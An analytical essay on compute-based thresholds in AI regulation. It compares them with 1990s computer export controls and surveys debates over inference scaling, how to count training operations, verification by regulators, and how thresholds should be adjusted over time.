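This first stage, pre-training, teaches a model to predict text. In later stages, the developer trains it to follow instructions and reason through problems. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP but without those improvements.

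A model can also do more calculation while it answers, by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by producing many attempts and choosing among them. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break the whole approach of training thresholds. He offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in computation per answer is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal amount of computation per answer:

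24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its actual training compute would be below every general threshold in the table, even though it would perform like a model above all of them.

This is only an illustration. The research he cites gives exchange rates from 0.5 to 1, so the result could be anywhere between 10^26 and 10^28. He also notes that many techniques stop benefiting from more computation after a certain point, and that the gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Cost is another limit. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one that uses 10,000 times the computation costs $100. Few people would pay that for a routine question, but someone looking for a flaw in a bank's software might.

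In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected later improvements to be incremental and unlikely to let a model skip several generations of pre-training. Ord's strongest evidence against this is OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI demonstrated it using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model used, apparently without reaching a plateau. This makes Heim and Koessler's forecast look too cautious, though it doesn't prove Ord's exchange rate.

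The software around a model also affects what it can do. Hooker notes that a model performs better when it can use tools or look up outside information, although such additions need little or no extra training compute. Oak Ridge had found something similar with ordinary computers, where good software choices made the same hardware about ten times as fast.

Counting the computation a model uses to answer users toward the threshold would be difficult. Ord points out that the present rules are meant to identify dangerous objects, whereas whether a model crossed a combined threshold would depend on how each customer used it. CTP officials avoided the same difficulty by rating a computer without regard to the program it ran. Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but he admits that this would be more complicated and harder to apply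 consistently.

Training compute can also overstate risk. Hooker compares two models with the same total training compute, only one of which has had safety training. Both fall on the same side of the threshold, although the one with safety training is much less likely to help a criminal.

### What to add together

Anyone who counts training operations has to settle questions similar to those exporters argued about in the 1990s: word length, shared circuits and which processors belonged to one machine.

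AI training now often uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. CTP weighted an 8-bit operation five sixths as much as a 16-bit one, and TPP weights it half as much, but Executive Order 14110 counted all operations equally, whether on whole numbers or floating-point numbers. Hooker objects that a model trained with less precise numbers usually performs worse, so models trained with the same number of operations may not pose the same risk. She also warned that the AI Act could miss training done with whole numbers because it mentions only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler recommend writing "operations" without "floating-point" for that reason.

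Training compute is harder to count when one company builds on another's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes it, and another continues the training with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the European threshold, but neither company has crossed it alone. Exporters upgrading a computer had to state the CTP of the whole enlarged system. Hooker points out that an AI model's training history may be hard to trace, because developers publish models at several stages of training and anyone can continue training them.

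A developer can also use a large model to write the training text for a smaller one. If a teacher model with 100 billion weights writes a trillion tokens, that takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The AI Act's explanatory text includes the generation of such synthetic data in the smaller model's cumulative training compute. Training the teacher might have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 250 times as much, and the smaller model benefits from that too. Whether any of the teacher's training compute should count towards the smaller model's total is a policy question.

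In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network works on each token. Suppose such a model has 600 billion weights, with 40 billion active at a time, and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. Counting only the active weights gives 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and counting all of them gives 3.6 × 10^25. The European threshold lies between the two. Hooker recommends including the computation for every expert, since they all contribute to performance. But if "operation" means one that the chips carried out, the smaller figure already includes each expert's work whenever it is active, and the larger figure adds operations that never took place.

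Hooker's question about whole systems is harder. A product might pass each request through ten models, each trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Their combined training compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but no single model reaches 10^25. CTP had a formula for combining processors, even if its coefficients were arbitrary, but Hooker found no guidance on combining models.

Special thresholds also raise the problem of deciding which models they cover. Order 14110 set the limit for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences at a thousandth of the general one. Hooker notes that a developer could keep such sequences below half of the training data so that only the higher limit applied. At least one biological model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded the lower limit by a factor of six, with no clear sign that it was more dangerous than its predecessors.

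Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting is not critical, because the compute used for the largest models has been growing about fourfold a year, so an error of a factor of two equals six months of growth. The same argument helped to excuse CTP's errors, but in both cases it does little to help a company just above the threshold.

They also advise counting only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually adds about 1 per cent to the total, and at most about 14 per cent in the language models they knew of. The AI Act counts compute from all stages of training. This is probably the better approach now, because developers have put much more computation into later training since 2024.

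### Who can check the figure

An official could recalculate a computer's CTP from its manual, at least while designs were simple, but an AI model's training compute is known mainly to its developer. Gupta and colleagues point out that most companies with well-known commercial models do not publish it, so outsiders rely on third-party estimates. According to Heim and Koessler, the officially reported training compute of only one model available in the EU exceeded 10^25 FLOP by July 2024, while analysts believed that several others, including GPT-4, had also exceeded that amount.

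Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has an independent technical means of verifying the figures that developers report. Regulators would also have to find training runs that developers did not report. Under CTP, a company could not hide a computer's speed from officials without also hiding it from customers, whereas an AI developer can advertise what its model does without disclosing how many operations training it took.

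Cloud companies hold some evidence that the developer doesn't control. They record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for them. Peak speed is a poor guide to how fast a program will run, but combined with these records it gives an upper limit on the operations a customer could have completed, so it is quite good for ruling out a breach of a compute threshold. For example, 1,500 H100s rented for 30 days could complete at most 3.8 × 10^24 operations at their 16-bit peak, or 7.7 × 10^24 at their 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. A training run on those chips could not have reached 10^25 operations.

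The calculation fails if the customer also owned chips or rented some from another company. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The H100 already contains counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them.

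Hidden data centres are the hardest case. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If 10,000 H100s are busy 40 per cent of the time, they reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Half as many chips would take about two months, so a developer could cross the threshold in a building that satellites might not identify.

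### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as an initial filter that exempts the great majority of models. Evaluators would then test the remaining models, and the results would determine what precautions the developer has to take. Heim and Koessler do not claim that 10^25 or 10^26 operations make a model dangerous.

Their case rests on a trade-off between how easy a measure is to take and how closely it tracks the risk. A developer can calculate training compute cheaply and before building the model, while testing for dangerous abilities is expensive and requires a finished model. They therefore argue that compute should trigger cheaper and more provisional duties, such as notifying the government, and that tests should decide the more expensive ones. They point to the EU's rules for online platforms, which require a risk assessment from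 any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, even though reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform harmful.

They also argue that the measure is hard to cheat. A developer that uses the same methods but cuts its training compute to stay below the threshold gets a less capable model, which is what the regulator wanted. CTP was easier to cheat, because a manufacturer could lower it by leaving out a multimedia unit that scientific programs hardly used. But the argument holds only while methods stay the same, and Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* replies that a threshold gives companies one more reason to find methods that need less compute. The extra incentive is probably small for most of them, since computation is already one of their largest costs.

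MTOPS limits, like FLOP thresholds, mostly selected cases for review. For most destinations, a rating above the limit led to a licence application, and officials then considered the buyer and the intended use. The two measures differ more in what the review can find out. A licensing official had to rely on what a foreign customer disclosed about its plans, whereas an evaluator can ask an AI model to write an attack program and see whether it works. Tests can miss abilities, for example if the evaluator doesn't give the model the tools its users will have, but they do examine the abilities that the rule is about.

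*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate models well. It adds that a registration requirement does little harm when applied to a company that didn't need to register, since the company only has to do some extra paperwork. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that thresholds are the best available way to reduce the burden of AI regulation.

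In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose an international system able to halt very large training runs. They argue that testing after training would be too late for this, and that a test for known dangers cannot detect unknown ones. They also considered memory speed and the connections between chips, but decided these were too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger. The Bureau of Industry and Security had rejected such additions to CTP's successor on similar grounds in 2006.

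### What the filter misses

Defenders of compute thresholds as a filter mostly discuss the less serious error, in which a harmless model falls above the threshold and its developer has to fill in forms. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold is a worse error, because nobody might examine it at all.

Gupta and colleagues focus on the second error. They compare two programs that outline objects in photographs, a task with uses from assessing damaged buildings to choosing military targets. UniLSeg, with 170 million weights, scores 81.7 out of 100 on a standard test, while PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scores 73.4. They explain the result by arguing that a model's capabilities depend on data as well as size, including data the model first receives when someone uses it. They want regulators to pay attention to datasets and to measure capabilities directly.

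The example shows that a small specialist can beat a large generalist. It is weaker evidence against the AI Act's threshold, which applies to general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous and say that other rules should cover them, such as those on the use of AI in a particular field. That is a fair answer if those rules exist, but in a country whose main AI law starts at 10^26 training operations, a specialised model below that threshold may face no comparable scrutiny.

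Ord's criticism is harder to answer in this way because it concerns general-purpose models. A filter placed before evaluation is useful only if almost all the models it exempts are harmless. If a customer can make an exempt model as capable as a covered one by paying for longer reasoning, the regulator has exempted a model that should have been evaluated. How often this happens depends on Ord's exchange rate, which nobody knows well.

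Hooker also objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number. The objection is fair, although a filter needs less justification than a prohibition. The US government did give reasons for its export thresholds, even if by August 2000 the main one was a sales forecast. Heim and Koessler describe the two numbers by their position in 2024, when 10^25 covered models at the frontier (the most advanced then available) and 10^26 covered only models beyond it. Their description doesn't explain why danger should begin at either number.

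### Which way to move the threshold

MTOPS thresholds became too low over time, so officials only had to raise them, but training compute thresholds become too low in some respects and too high in others at the same time.

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, as it did until about 2024, a regulator that wants to cover only the few most advanced models has to raise its threshold tenfold about every 20 months. Under a fixed threshold, the number of covered models grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. These forecasts depend on growth in training compute, which could slow, as Ord thought it already had for pre-training.

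Meanwhile, developers are getting more capability from each operation. Ord estimates that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 falls about fourfold a year, through better methods and cheaper chips together. Heim and Koessler report that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. Better methods would then account for the remaining factor of 4/1.4, or about 2.9. At that rate, a regulator that wants to cover every model above a fixed level of capability would have to lower its compute threshold tenfold about every 26 months. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two sources.

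Whether a compute threshold should follow the frontier or track a fixed level of capability depends on its purpose. One reason to follow the frontier, given by Aarne and Petrie, is that those with the most compute are likely to stay ahead and can use their better models to build defences against what weaker models can do. This assumes that such defences are possible and that the leaders will build them. For a danger such as a new pathogen, where one successful attack may be enough, tracking a fixed level of capability seems safer.

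The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold without new legislation, but Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for doing so. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower a threshold whenever a model matches the previous best results on a broad set of tests with less compute. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* recommends thresholds that adjust over time. Cohere, where Hooker led a research group, develops AI models and so has an interest in the outcome.

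Hooker proposes that regulators audit the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures. This resembles the proposal to tie computer exports to the Top500 list. It would keep the number of audits manageable, and nobody would have to predict how fast models improve. But every developer would have to report, including the small ones that a fixed threshold exempts, and none could be sure before training a model whether it would be audited.
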